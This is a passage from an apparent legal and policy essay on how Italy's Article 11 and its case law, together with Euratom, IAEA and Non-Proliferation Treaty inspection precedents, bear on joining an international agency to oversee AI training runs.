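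The Constitutional Court ruled that the Genoa judges could deal with the problem themselves. It restated the rule a year later: once a judge finds that a Community regulation covers the case, the judge must apply it, whether the Italian law is older or newer than the regulation. Cossiri, in *Cammino comunitario della Corte costituzionale*, stresses that the Court treated Community law and Italian law as separate legal orders with different areas of competence, rather than placing one above the other. An Italian statute therefore does not apply in an area that the treaty has given to the Community. The jurist Gallo observes that, after twenty years, the Court had in substance come into line with the Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

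Antonio La Pergola, the reporting judge in Granital, later compared the result to the supremacy clause of the United States Constitution. According to della Cananea, the Court extended the duty to public administrations in 1989, so officials as well as judges must ignore Italian rules that conflict with directly applicable European law.

An AI agency would benefit greatly from the same treatment, because officials in Lombardy would have to admit its inspectors even if a later Italian statute forbade it. But the Court developed this rule for a Community with its own lawmaking bodies and court. An agency created by an ordinary treaty would have to rely on Article 117, under which only the Constitutional Court could strike down the statute.

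### The counter-limits and the Taricco dispute

The counter-limits also come from Frontini. The Court thought it hard to imagine, even in the abstract, that EEC regulations would violate civil or political rights, because they dealt with economic matters. It nevertheless said that Article 11 permits limits on sovereignty only for the aims named in the article, so Italy could not have given the Community power to violate the fundamental principles of the constitutional order or the inalienable rights of the person. If anyone ever interpreted the treaty in such an "aberrant" way, the Court would review whether the treaty was still compatible with those principles.

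This protection is difficult to use. The Court said it could not review individual regulations, because its jurisdiction covers only Italian laws. It would have to strike down part of the execution law instead. Parliament could not easily restore that part, because the Court held in judgment 1146 of 1988, which Lupo cites, that even a constitutional amendment may not subvert the supreme principles.

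The Court came closest to using the counter-limits against European law in the Taricco dispute, which began with a prosecution for VAT fraud. Italian law sets a time limit for punishing most crimes. Interruptions during proceedings could generally extend the limit by only a quarter, so many complicated fraud cases expired before a final judgment. In September 2015 the Court of Justice held that this could harm the EU's finances, because part of VAT revenue goes into the EU budget. It told Italian judges to set the time limit aside if it prevented effective punishment in a significant number of serious cases.

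This could lead to defendants being convicted of offences that would otherwise have lapsed. Limitation periods belong to substantive criminal law in Italy, and Article 25 of the Constitution forbids punishment except under a law already in force when the person acted. In order 24 of 2017, the Constitutional Court called this rule a supreme principle. It objected that the defendants could not have foreseen the change and that judges could not tell what a "significant number" of cases was. It did not strike anything down, but asked the Court of Justice whether Italian judges had to follow the 2015 ruling even when it conflicted with a supreme principle. It left little doubt that it would not accept the answer if the Court of Justice said they did.

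The Court of Justice answered in December 2017 that judges did not have to set the time limit aside if doing so would make the criminal law too uncertain or apply it retroactively. In judgment 115 of 2018, the Constitutional Court then held that the Taricco rule was too vague for Italian judges to apply, even to offences committed after 2015, but it left the execution law intact. The Constitutional Court has never annulled any part of the laws that execute the European treaties, although in judgment 238 of 2014 it refused to give effect to an international rule on the immunity of foreign states.

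The threat was enough in Taricco because the two courts had a formal way of putting questions to each other. An AI agency might have no court that Italian judges could consult before refusing to cooperate. The dispute also bears on how a treaty should define offences. Company directors facing prison for training a model with "dangerous capabilities" could complain of the same vagueness. A numerical compute threshold would be easier to defend, though it is a crude measure of danger.

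### Why the human rights convention falls outside Article 11

In 2007 the Constitutional Court had to decide whether the European Convention on Human Rights should be treated like Community law. Judgments 348 and 349 concerned Italian laws under which the state paid people much less than market value for land it took. The European Court of Human Rights had found such payments too low. Some Italian judges had begun to set aside national laws that conflicted with the Convention, as they did with laws that conflicted with Community regulations.

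The Constitutional Court ruled that Italian judges had no power to set aside national laws that conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention places duties on states, but it does not create a supranational legal order or a body that can make directly applicable rules. It therefore involves no limitation of sovereignty, as the Court repeated in 2011. A judge must first try to interpret the Italian law in line with the Convention and, if that is impossible, refer it to the Constitutional Court, which can annul the law under Article 117.

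The Strasbourg court can find Italy in breach and order it to pay compensation, but Italy decides how to change its law afterwards, whereas the High Authority could act against San Michele directly. The constitutional tests also differ. Rules that enter through Article 11 have to respect only the counter-limits, while the 2007 judgments require the Convention to comply with the whole Constitution. A weak AI agency that only judged whether Italy had kept its promises would therefore be easier to join than a strong one, but its rules would have less protection inside Italy.

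### Simple majorities and the missing referendum

By 1992 the Communities dealt with much more than coal, steel and grain. The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and prepared for a single currency, and critics asked whether Parliament could still transfer so much power by simple majority. De Gasperi's argument gave them some support, because he had said that Article 11 was enough only while the states kept most of their sovereignty, and control over money is a large part of sovereignty.

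Italy's procedure looked weak compared with France's. Since 1946 a French constitutional text has allowed limits on sovereignty "necessary for the organization and defense of the peace", words very close to those of Article 11. According to della Cananea, the French Constitutional Council nevertheless found that the Constitution prevented ratification of the Maastricht Treaty. France amended its Constitution and held a referendum on the treaty. Italy ratified it in the usual way despite requests for a popular vote, and most of its leading politicians paid little attention to its contents. A state that copies Article 11 therefore cannot assume that its constitutional court will interpret the words as Italy's did.

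Lupo reports that many people in the 1990s thought Article 11 was no longer an adequate basis for European integration and wanted the "sovereign people" to have more say in new transfers. In 1997, a parliamentary commission on constitutional reform, chaired by Massimo D'Alema, proposed that any new limitation of sovereignty should need an absolute majority in Parliament and could go to a referendum. The reform failed, and Italy still has no such rule.

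Defenders of the Italian method point out that the other founding states also avoided constitutional amendments at first. In the 1950s a two-thirds requirement would have let the Communists and Socialists together block a policy that both parties later supported. According to Mangione, the Communists fully committed to Europe under Enrico Berlinguer, who became party leader in 1972. Italians also backed further integration in an advisory referendum in 1989, and the 2001 reform of Article 117 put Community law into the constitutional text through the harder amendment procedure.

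These replies justify the 1952 decision better than the 1992 one. The 1989 referendum came before the Maastricht Treaty, so voters could not approve its terms, and the 2001 reform came after Italy had given up its monetary policy. Consent given after a transfer may make it legitimate in practice, but it leaves voters little real choice. A government that wanted lasting support for an AI agency could approve the agency's treaty by ordinary law and still seek a larger majority than the Constitution requires.

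### Could Italy leave?

The EU treaty lets a member state withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". The Italian Constitution does not mention withdrawal, and Lupo finds lawyers divided over what those requirements are. Some think Italy could leave by an ordinary law repealing the execution law, since it joined by ordinary law. Others think leaving would require a constitutional law, because Articles 11 and 117 now support Italy's membership. Voters could not force an exit by themselves, because Article 75 forbids referendums to repeal laws that authorise the ratification of treaties.

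Lupo goes further and argues that Italy could not leave the Union even by constitutional amendment. In his view, decades of integration have made membership a supreme principle, so leaving would require a new constitution. He admits that this depends on reading the Constitution in light of its development since 1948. The argument is hard to reconcile with the permissive wording of Article 11, which names no organisation. In Costa, the Constitutional Court also rejected a milder version of it, that a state which had limited its sovereignty could not recover its freedom of action by statute. But constitutional reforms have since added references to the European Union, which makes the case for requiring a constitutional law to leave more plausible than it was in 1964.

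Little of this would protect a new AI agency. It would have no decades of shared law behind it and no mention in the Constitution, so Parliament could probably approve Italy's withdrawal by ordinary law if Italy followed the treaty's exit procedure. A government could join the agency and then leave once an Italian company was ready to train a frontier model. The treaty could make this harder by requiring a long notice period, during which the agency would keep its powers over training runs in Italy.

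## The United Nations and NATO: unequal membership and a refused judgment

Italy first applied to join the United Nations in 1947, and the Soviet Union vetoed its applications for years. It joined on 14 December 1955, when a deal between the two Cold War blocs admitted sixteen countries on the same day. The drafters of Article 11 had the UN in mind, so Italy's membership is a good test of what "conditions of equality" can mean.

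### What Italy accepted

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states must carry out the decisions of the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) settles disputes between states, and under Article 94 members must comply with its rulings in any case to which they are a party. The Italian Parliament gave the Charter effect inside Italy through an ordinary law of August 1957.

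The Constitutional Court bases the second of these duties on Article 11. Its judgment 238 of 2014, available in English as Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014*, described the binding force of ICJ rulings as one of the limitations of sovereignty that Italy had accepted for the sake of peace and justice among nations. But the Security Council normally addresses states, which must then turn its sanctions into rules for their own banks and companies, so the UN is not a supranational body like the European Communities. An AI agency that ordered governments to stop training runs would work similarly to the UN.

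### The veto and "conditions of equality"

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats on the Security Council, and each can veto any substantive decision, including enforcement measures against itself. Italy must win election to a two-year seat and never has a veto. The other members cannot remove the permanent members' privileges on their own, because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five.

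The equality that Article 11 requires probably does not mean identical rights, because the deputies wrote the clause for the United Nations and are unlikely to have set a condition that would have kept Italy out. Gino Pieri complained in 1947 that the Security Council, in effect, gave states unequal rights, but the Constituent Assembly adopted the article anyway. The Constitutional Court did not demand identical rights in the European cases either.

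A looser reading requires equal treatment only among states in the same position. Italy has the same rights in the UN as Japan, Brazil or any other country outside the five permanent members. The usual defence of the veto is that no system for keeping the peace could have worked in 1945 without the strongest powers, which would not have joined without a veto. This argument fits judgment 300 of 1984, in which the Constitutional Court allowed unequal treatment where peace and justice require it. The weakness of the looser reading is that somebody has to decide which states are in the same position, and a powerful state can usually find a category that includes only itself and its allies.

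On the most permissive reading, the equality condition requires only that every state freely consent to the same text. All UN members accept the same Charter, which proclaims their sovereign equality, and Italy had asked to join. By contrast, the victors of the war had largely dictated the peace treaty that Italy signed in 1947. But almost every treaty rests on consent, so the condition would add very little. Dossetti wanted it to protect a weak country under pressure, and this reading would fail to do that, because a government that depended on imported AI chips, for example, might consent to almost anything.

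The most convincing of these readings is that states in the same position must be treated equally, provided that the organisation's purpose justifies each privilege. Extra votes for the United States and China in an AI agency could be justified if the agency could not work without them. A right to block inspections of their own laboratories would be much harder to justify, because many of the most dangerous training runs would probably take place there. A government that wanted to accept such a right could still point out that Italy has accepted a similar one in the Security Council since 1955. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons, raises the same difficulty.

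### NATO and the duty to help

Italy joined NATO in 1949, six years before it entered the UN. According to Citino, De Gasperi had turned down a British and American request to join a Western European defence pact, and the decision to join NATO was painful. Historians have tended to think that Article 11 played no part in that decision because NATO did not seem to limit sovereignty. Citino shows from the records of the ratification law that Parliament did discuss whether a duty of mutual defence broke the article's promise to reject war, and whether it took military decisions away from Italy.

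Article 5 of the NATO treaty requires each ally to assist any other that is attacked by taking "such action as it deems necessary", so the duty is less automatic than Citino says. Italy decides for itself what to do, and NATO's governing council works by consensus. The treaty therefore imposes a heavy obligation without letting an outside body decide for Italy, and the historians seem largely right about the law, though they seem wrong about the debate. Italian courts later held that NATO's defensive work serves an interest of the highest constitutional importance and is compatible with Article 11, but the Constitutional Court has never had occasion to rule on the point.

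NATO's 1951 Status of Forces Agreement limits Italian sovereignty more clearly. In February 1998 a low-flying American military jet cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, in the Alps, and killed 20 people. The agreement gave the United States the first right to try the crew, so Italy could not prosecute them, and an American court martial acquitted the pilot of manslaughter. An AI agency would probably want some immunity for its inspectors too, and Italians would then ask who could judge an inspector who caused harm.

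### The forced-labour claims

The Constitutional Court faced a similar question in 2014, in three claims against Germany. German forces captured one man in Italy and deported him to the Mauthausen concentration camp in June 1944. They seized another in a Verona hospital and sent him to a subcamp of Buchenwald. A third man died as a slave labourer at Kahla, in Thuringia, and lies in a mass grave with about 6,000 other prisoners. The two survivors and the third man's heirs asked a court in Florence for damages.

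Under international custom, the courts of one state may not try another state for acts of public authority. In 2004 Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, made an exception for crimes against humanity, and in 2008 Germany took Italy to the ICJ. On 3 February 2012 the ICJ ruled for Germany, finding that custom still gave a state immunity from civil claims in foreign courts over the conduct of its armed forces in war, however serious the crimes. It saw no conflict with the ban on such crimes, because immunity settles only whether a foreign court may hear the claim.

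The ICJ also objected that Italian courts had helped creditors collect by allowing a mortgage on Villa Vigoni, a property Germany used for non-commercial purposes, and by declaring Greek judgments against Germany enforceable in Italy (Corte di Cassazione, 2026, judgment 8785). It told Italy to ensure that these decisions ceased to have effect. It recognised that the victims might have no legal remedy left and suggested that the two governments negotiate.

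Italy complied at first. The Court of Cassation dropped its exception, and in January 2013 Parliament passed a law that required judges to refuse such cases and let Germany reopen final judgments. The Florence court then asked the Constitutional Court whether this compliance was compatible with Article 24 of the Constitution, which guarantees access to a court, and Article 2, which protects inviolable rights.

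### Why the Constitutional Court refused

The government's lawyers defended the ICJ's ruling by arguing that Article 11 obliged Italy to respect international custom as the ICJ defined it. The Constitutional Court agreed that only the ICJ could say what the custom was and that no Italian judge could review its answer. But the Constitutional Court said that it alone could decide whether the custom could enter Italian law.

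The Court then asked what would be left of a right that nobody could invoke before a judge. It accepted that immunity may restrict access to a court where a strong public interest justifies it, for example when a foreign state is exercising its genuine public functions, but held that deportation, slave labour and massacres were not such functions. Germany had confirmed that the victims had no other judicial remedy, so immunity would have sacrificed their right completely. The Court concluded that the part of the custom granting immunity for these acts had never entered Italian law.

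The Court dealt separately with the duty to obey the ICJ under Article 94 of the UN Charter, because that duty had entered Italian law through the 1957 execution law. It struck down the 1957 law only to the extent that it obliged Italian judges to follow the 2012 ruling in cases of war crimes and crimes against humanity. The rest of the law remained in force, including the general duty to obey the ICJ. The Court also annulled the provision of the 2013 law requiring judges to refuse the claims. It thus enforced its counter-limits from Frontini against a UN treaty.

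The Court cited a European precedent that is closer to the work of an AI agency because it concerned an ordinary sanctions decision rather than a war crime. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that froze the assets of people on a UN list of suspected terrorists. The EU had adopted the regulation to carry out Security Council resolutions, but the UN gave the people on the list no adequate way to challenge their inclusion.

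### Germany returns to The Hague

After 2014, Italian courts turned down Germany's requests to reopen the judgments it had lost, and more victims sued. Germany went back to the ICJ on 29 April 2022. *Jurisdictional Immunities*, a 2022 EAPIL article, records that Germany asked for a declaration that Italy was violating its immunity by hearing the claims and by seizing or threatening to seize German state property. Germany counted at least 25 new cases. According to *Germany takes Italy to court over Nazi compensation claims*, Germany said that the Constitutional Court had acted "in conscious violation of international law".

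Germany also requested an urgent order to stop Italy from auctioning German state property. The next day, the Italian government issued a decree that ended enforcement proceedings against Germany and created a fund to pay the victims instead. Germany then withdrew its urgent request. To be paid from the fund, a claimant needs a final judgment awarding damages and must have started the lawsuit by 28 June 2023, according to a press release from the Italian Constitutional Court (2023). A Senato della Repubblica document lists the fund's budget as €20 million for 2023 and about €11.8 million a year from 2024 to 2026.

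A Rome judge doubted that Parliament could take away the victims' power to enforce their judgments. In judgment 159 of 2023, the Constitutional Court said that the right to a court includes enforcement, and that the state may not sacrifice enforcement completely unless the victims get in some other way what the judgment gave them. It upheld the decree because of the fund, calling the measure "virtuous, although costly" because it respected Italy's international obligations while guaranteeing victims prompt payment in full.

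This settled only part of the dispute with Germany. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *From Rome with Love*, three of the six requests in Germany's application are obsolete because they concerned seizures of property. The other three concern the lawsuits themselves, which Italian courts still hear. In December 2024 the International Court of Justice (2024) suspended the case, with both countries' agreement, until one of them asks to resume it.

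The fund also left out some of the victims whose claims had led to the dispute. In June 1944 German troops killed 218 civilians in the Greek village of Distomo. A Greek court awarded their families compensation in 1997, but the Greek justice minister did not authorise enforcement, so the creditors sought it in Italy. To satisfy a claim of about €49.6 million, they tried to seize money that Italian railway companies might owe to Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway. They cannot use the fund because they are foreigners seeking damages for a crime committed abroad.

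In April 2026 the Court of Cassation held that the decree could not end the Greek families' proceedings. According to Castellaneta and Maciocchi's *Foreign victims of the Third Reich can execute sentences on German property*, the court reasoned that Parliament may stop creditors from enforcing a judgment only if the Italian state takes over the debt. The families may still get nothing from Deutsche Bahn, because a Rome court has ruled that the company is legally separate from the German state. An appeal against that ruling was pending in April. Greek lawyers quoted in The Brussels Times' *Italy* (2026) warned that Germany could return to the ICJ or that Italy could pass another law to block the families.

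Italian victims continue to win damages in court. In November 2026 a Florence court ordered Germany to pay more than €1.18 million plus interest to the 79-year-old son of a man who survived the 1944 massacre at Sant'Anna di Stazzema. The father had lost his mother, his wife and two children, according to il Giornale's *Strage di Sant’Anna di Stazzema, Germania condannata a risarcire il figlio* (2026). But the Court of Cassation has ruled that victims with access to the fund can collect only from it, and the fund's whole budget for 2023 to 2026 would cover fewer than fifty awards of that size.

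### A court for the people an agency harms

An AI agency's decisions could fail in Italy for the same reason the ICJ's ruling did. Suppose the agency refused a licence to an Italian company, or an inspector leaked the design of the company's model. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts. If the agency had no tribunal of its own, the company could ask an Italian judge to refer the execution law to the Constitutional Court.

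The company's case would be weaker than that of the deported workers, because it would be complaining about lost business and the Constitutional Court accepts limits on access to a court when a strong public interest requires them. But the San Michele case concerned only a steelmaker's money, and the Court still insisted on access to an independent court, so an agency without a tribunal would be taking a serious risk. The 2023 judgment suggests another solution, in which the agency's decision stands and the Italian state compensates the company, though taxpayers would then pay for decisions their government did not make.

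Germany's complaint points to a wider danger, because if Italy may ignore a binding judgment on the basis of its own constitution, other countries can do the same for constitutional principles that may be less admirable. In July 2015 Russia's Constitutional Court, citing the Italian judgment in support, held that Russia could refuse to carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that conflicted with its constitution. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company could easily claim that national security was a supreme principle of its constitution.

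Defenders of the Italian judgment can answer that it was narrow and that international bodies can address the reason for it. The Constitutional Court refused one ruling, for one class of crimes, because the victims had no other way to obtain a remedy. Refusals of this kind have also led to improvements. In 1989 the Constitutional Court objected that the European Court of Justice sometimes denied the benefit of a ruling to the people who had brought the case, and the European court changed its practice. In December 2009, after the European Court of Justice had annulled the asset freeze, the Security Council created an ombudsperson's office to review requests for removal from its terrorist list.

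That answer is persuasive for governments acting in good faith. But a government could still copy the form of the Italian argument without its substance, and no neutral judge decides which refusals are sincere. A tribunal inside the AI agency would at least remove the best excuse for refusing. The treaty should also specify whether an order to stop a training run remains in force while the tribunal reviews it, because a company could finish the run within months, whereas the dispute between Italy and Germany has continued since 2004.

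## Nuclear inspection: Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Lehane, Belfield and PauseAI all cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for overseeing AI. The first plan for controlling nuclear energy went much further than the IAEA does, and it failed. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations for the American government on 14 June 1946, twelve days after Italians elected their Constituent Assembly. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could still do less dangerous work, such as running research reactors, under license from the authority.

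Baruch built on a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The group doubted that inspection alone could work. The same plants can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess how a government intended to use them. If only the authority could run such plants, anyone else running one would already be breaking the rules.

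The plan failed mainly because neither side would go first. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before it accepted controls. Baruch also insisted that no state be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the Soviet Union refused. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

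Governments settled for less in 1957, when they founded the IAEA to promote civilian nuclear energy and check that states did not divert it to weapons. That same year, six of them agreed to stronger controls among themselves by creating Euratom.

### Euratom's powers over firms

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and deal with companies directly. The current treaty, the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (European Union, 2016), requires anyone who runs a nuclear installation to declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Operators must also keep records that let the Commission account for all the ores, source materials and fissile materials they use or produce. A regulation in force since 6 July 2025 sets out how operators report (European Commission, 2025).

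The Commission must consult the Italian government only once about each inspector, before the inspector's first assignment in Italy. Inspectors "shall at all times have access to all places and data" needed for the checks, and to the people who handle the material. Italian officials may accompany them but may not delay the visit. If a firm refuses entry, the Commission asks the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. In either case, the Italian authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get in.

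This procedure is well worth copying for an AI agency. It gives the firm judicial review and the inspectors a quick decision, and it leaves physical force to the national police. It clearly limits sovereignty in the sense of Article 11, yet Italy accepted it by ordinary law in 1957.

On paper, Euratom even resembles the owner that Baruch proposed. Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty makes all special fissile materials, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community if they are subject to its checks. France had argued for ownership and a supply monopoly during the negotiations of 1955–1957. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* reports that the French delegation said a monopoly would guarantee equal access for everyone and make controls effective. France also hoped that Euratom would carry as much weight in nuclear affairs as the United States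 or the Soviet Union. The six governments fought hard over the proposal, and the treaty's next article greatly weakens the Community's ownership by giving whoever properly acquires the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's obligations.

The Commission can punish a firm by issuing a warning, withdrawing financial or technical help, placing the firm under outside administration for up to four months, or taking away some or all of its nuclear material. Outside administration needs the agreement of the firm's own government, which must approve the administrators.

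### The containers at Lingen

The European Commission put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, which made reactor fuel at Lingen in north-west Germany, under administration in 1990 after the company accidentally shipped uranium to the United States. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure* (1990) describes what happened. On 8 May a worker left a pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, with three boxes still on it holding 147 kilograms of uranium oxide enriched to at most 3.95%. Three days later another employee assumed the boxes were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels with ones marked "empty" and sent them off with a routine shipment. They went by lorry to Luxembourg and then by cargo plane to Seattle. Nobody at Lingen noticed until the American parent company ran a radiation check on 15 May. Lingen told the Commission the next day.

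The Commission found no intention to divert the uranium, but it held that the company had exported material without notice and kept inaccurate records. It considered a warning too mild for such serious negligence. It placed the company under administration for the full four months, but only for matters connected with nuclear checks. The administrators could read any document, enter any office and give any instruction to managers and staff. They had to correct the company's internal rules and see that people followed them.

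Germany agreed to the appointments, and the administrators started on 21 August. The company sued on 6 October. It said it had already tightened its procedures, and that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. An appeal suspends a Euratom sanction unless the Court of Justice orders otherwise, so in November the Commission asked for immediate enforcement. *Order of the Court* (1990) granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the administration was due to end. By then the company no longer objected. The court did not give its final judgment in *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993) until January 1993.

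The case shows that an international body can take over part of a private company's management under a power that Italy has also accepted. It is weak evidence of how that would work against a determined opponent, because this firm had about 200 employees, reported its own mistake and had no government supporting it. A government asked to help put its most valuable AI company under outside control might not agree on an administrator. Euratom's rule that appeals suspend sanctions would also work badly for orders to stop a training run.

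### How the IAEA checks a state

Under its agreement with the IAEA, a state must declare all its nuclear material and the design of its nuclear facilities. Italy's agreement was signed in 1973 by the IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons, and it took effect in 1977. Italian operators therefore report to the European Commission, which checks their accounts and passes them on to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors verify Euratom's work, often during joint visits, and can take their own measurements. Italy closed its last power reactors in 1990, but it still has nuclear waste and research sites to inspect.

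Next, operators account for their material by dividing the plant into areas, recording every batch that enters or leaves each one, and regularly measuring the stock. Inspectors compare the measurements with the records. At Lingen the annual check found a difference of about 0.1% of the stock, which the Commission took as a sign that nobody had diverted material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors count AI chips in a similar way, though chips in many small data centres can carry out one large training run together.

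Inspectors also weigh items, take samples, and install cameras and seals so they can tell what happened between visits. How often they come depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

If the inspectors cannot account for material or a state keeps them out, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The board can find the state in breach of its agreement, demand that it remedy the breach, and report it to the Security Council. The Council can then order sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them.

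Iran shows where this sequence can break down. The board found Iran in breach of its agreement on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began (IAEA, 2026). It had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Its director general later asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged plants (IAEA, 2025).

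A year later, the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) complained that the agency still could not verify the highly enriched uranium because Iran would not cooperate. Also in 2026, the IAEA's board repeated its call for Iran to end the breach. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported in November that inspectors had visited only the undamaged plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Iran cited security concerns and an American reward for information about its nuclear programme.

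The inspectors could report publicly which material they could no longer track, but they could not get back into the sites by themselves. Euratom can call on a court and the national police because its members accept both. An AI agency without similar support would depend on the host state continuing to open its data centres, and a government that feared spying or attack could find a reason to keep inspectors out.

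### Looking for what states do not declare

Material accounting can miss material that a state does not declare, and Iraq exploited this weakness. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that it had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their basic agreement. A state that accepts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more kinds of places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces to look for traces of undeclared work. The state may cover up commercially sensitive equipment if inspectors can still check what they came to check. The protocol has applied in Italy and the other Euratom countries since 2004.

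The IAEA can conclude more about states that have an Additional Protocol. According to the agency, 137 states had both a full agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, and it was still looking into possible undeclared activities in most of the others. For 31 states without the protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use.

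AI inspectors would need rights similar to those in the Additional Protocol, because a government or company that wanted to hide a training run would not list the data centre. However, those rights required another treaty and many years of persuasion. A country considering an AI agency should therefore expect the agency's powers to grow, and should decide in advance whether each extension needs a new vote in parliament.

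### Budget and staff

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It employs about 2,500 people across all its work. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or roughly €130,000 for each place it inspected in 2024. The training runs that an AI agency would supervise are far more expensive, since Belfield expected a single run to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars.

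The IAEA has trouble collecting even this much. In June 2026 it had only enough money to operate until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not paid their contributions, according to *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put the unpaid part of the 2025 regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total. *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (nuclear-news, 2026) attributes the crisis to late payment by the richest members, above all the United States and China, which together account for 45% of the budget.

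The same two countries would probably pay for much of an AI agency and host most of the companies it inspected. Either country could weaken the agency by paying late, even while admitting its inspectors. A levy on AI developers or large data centres would give the agency a steadier income, but the agency would then depend on the firms it supervised.

### Inspectors without licences

The IAEA publishes safety standards and reviews a country's regulator when the country asks, but national authorities license reactors. The agency also leaves the protection of nuclear sites to governments. Its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) describes nuclear security as entirely the state's responsibility.

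Euratom comes closer to licensing in one respect. The Commission must approve the techniques that firms use to reprocess spent fuel, a process that can yield plutonium for weapons. But it may consider only what its checks on diversion require, not whether the plant is safe or worth building. The Court of Justice later gave Euratom a wider role in safety. In a case about an international safety convention, the court refused to separate protecting the public's health from the safety of radiation sources, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Each member state still licenses its own reactors.

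Nuclear energy is therefore a good precedent for giving an AI agency the power to inspect, but a poor one for giving it the power to license. The only serious plan for an international body to license nuclear energy was the American one of 1946. Supporters of AI licensing can reply that a reactor accident mostly harms the country that approved the reactor and that country's neighbours, whereas a dangerous model could spread everywhere at once. That may be a good reason to go beyond the nuclear system, but supporters then cannot cite the IAEA's record as evidence that governments would agree to do so.

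### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Italy

The agency carries out its most important checks under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gives its members openly unequal duties. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections to verify that they keep this promise. The five promise not to help others acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for this. Every member keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy.

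Italy signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 28 January 1969. Its government declared that nothing in the treaty should obstruct Western European unification, and that the treaty was compatible with Italy's existing security agreements. The first point left open the possibility of a future European federation inheriting French or British nuclear weapons. The second protected Italy's place in NATO, under which American nuclear weapons were stationed in Italy.

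Ratification took more than six years. Italy and the other Euratom members without nuclear weapons had agreed to wait until Euratom and the IAEA settled how to divide the inspections. They did not want the IAEA to displace Euratom, and they worried that France, which had stayed outside the treaty, would escape checks that applied to their own industries. The 1973 agreement resolved much of this concern. Italy still hesitated because many of its politicians and diplomats disliked joining a permanent second class of states. It deposited its ratification on 2 May 1975, together with West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, three days before the treaty's first review conference opened.

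Parliament had authorised ratification by ordinary law in April. Article 80 requires such a law for any political treaty, so its use does not show whether Parliament relied on Article 11. Most of the treaty did not need Article 11, since a promise not to build a bomb, like the duty to help NATO allies, leaves no decision to an outside body. The inspections did limit Italy's sovereignty, though Italy had already accepted similar ones from Euratom.

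Italy accepted those inspections on equal terms with Japan, Sweden and West Germany, but not with the five nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's statute declares "the sovereign equality of all its members", yet the agency inspects the nuclear-weapon states only under voluntary agreements and at selected facilities. In the United Kingdom, the agency chose four facilities on two sites and carried out 31 inspections, according to the *Safeguards annual report 2025* from ONR, the British nuclear regulator.

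The government could have defended this arrangement, like the UN veto, on grounds of peace. The five would not have given up their weapons to join a treaty, and Italy would have been in more danger if twenty or thirty countries had the bomb. Critics could answer that the treaty classifies countries by a date, so nothing a country does later can change its category. The treaty was also originally set to last only 25 years, as Italy had wanted, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995 while the five still had their weapons.

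The peace argument justifies exempting weapons from inspection better than it justifies exempting civilian reactors. Inspectors who examined bombs could learn how to build them, which is a good reason to keep them away, but that reason doesn't apply to civilian reactors. Countries like Italy complained that inspections would burden their industries and spare their competitors. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA. Euratom treats its members more evenly, because its inspectors check civilian material in France as they do in Italy. Its treaty exempts defence material in any member state, but France is now the only member with nuclear weapons.

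An AI treaty would be hard to reconcile with Article 11 if it exempted every country that had trained a frontier model before a certain date. The exempt laboratories would compete commercially with the inspected firms, and Italy could never join the exempt group. A compute threshold that applied everywhere would avoid both problems. For now, most inspectors would then go to the United States and China, and very few to Italy.

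## Chemical weapons inspection in Italy and the United States

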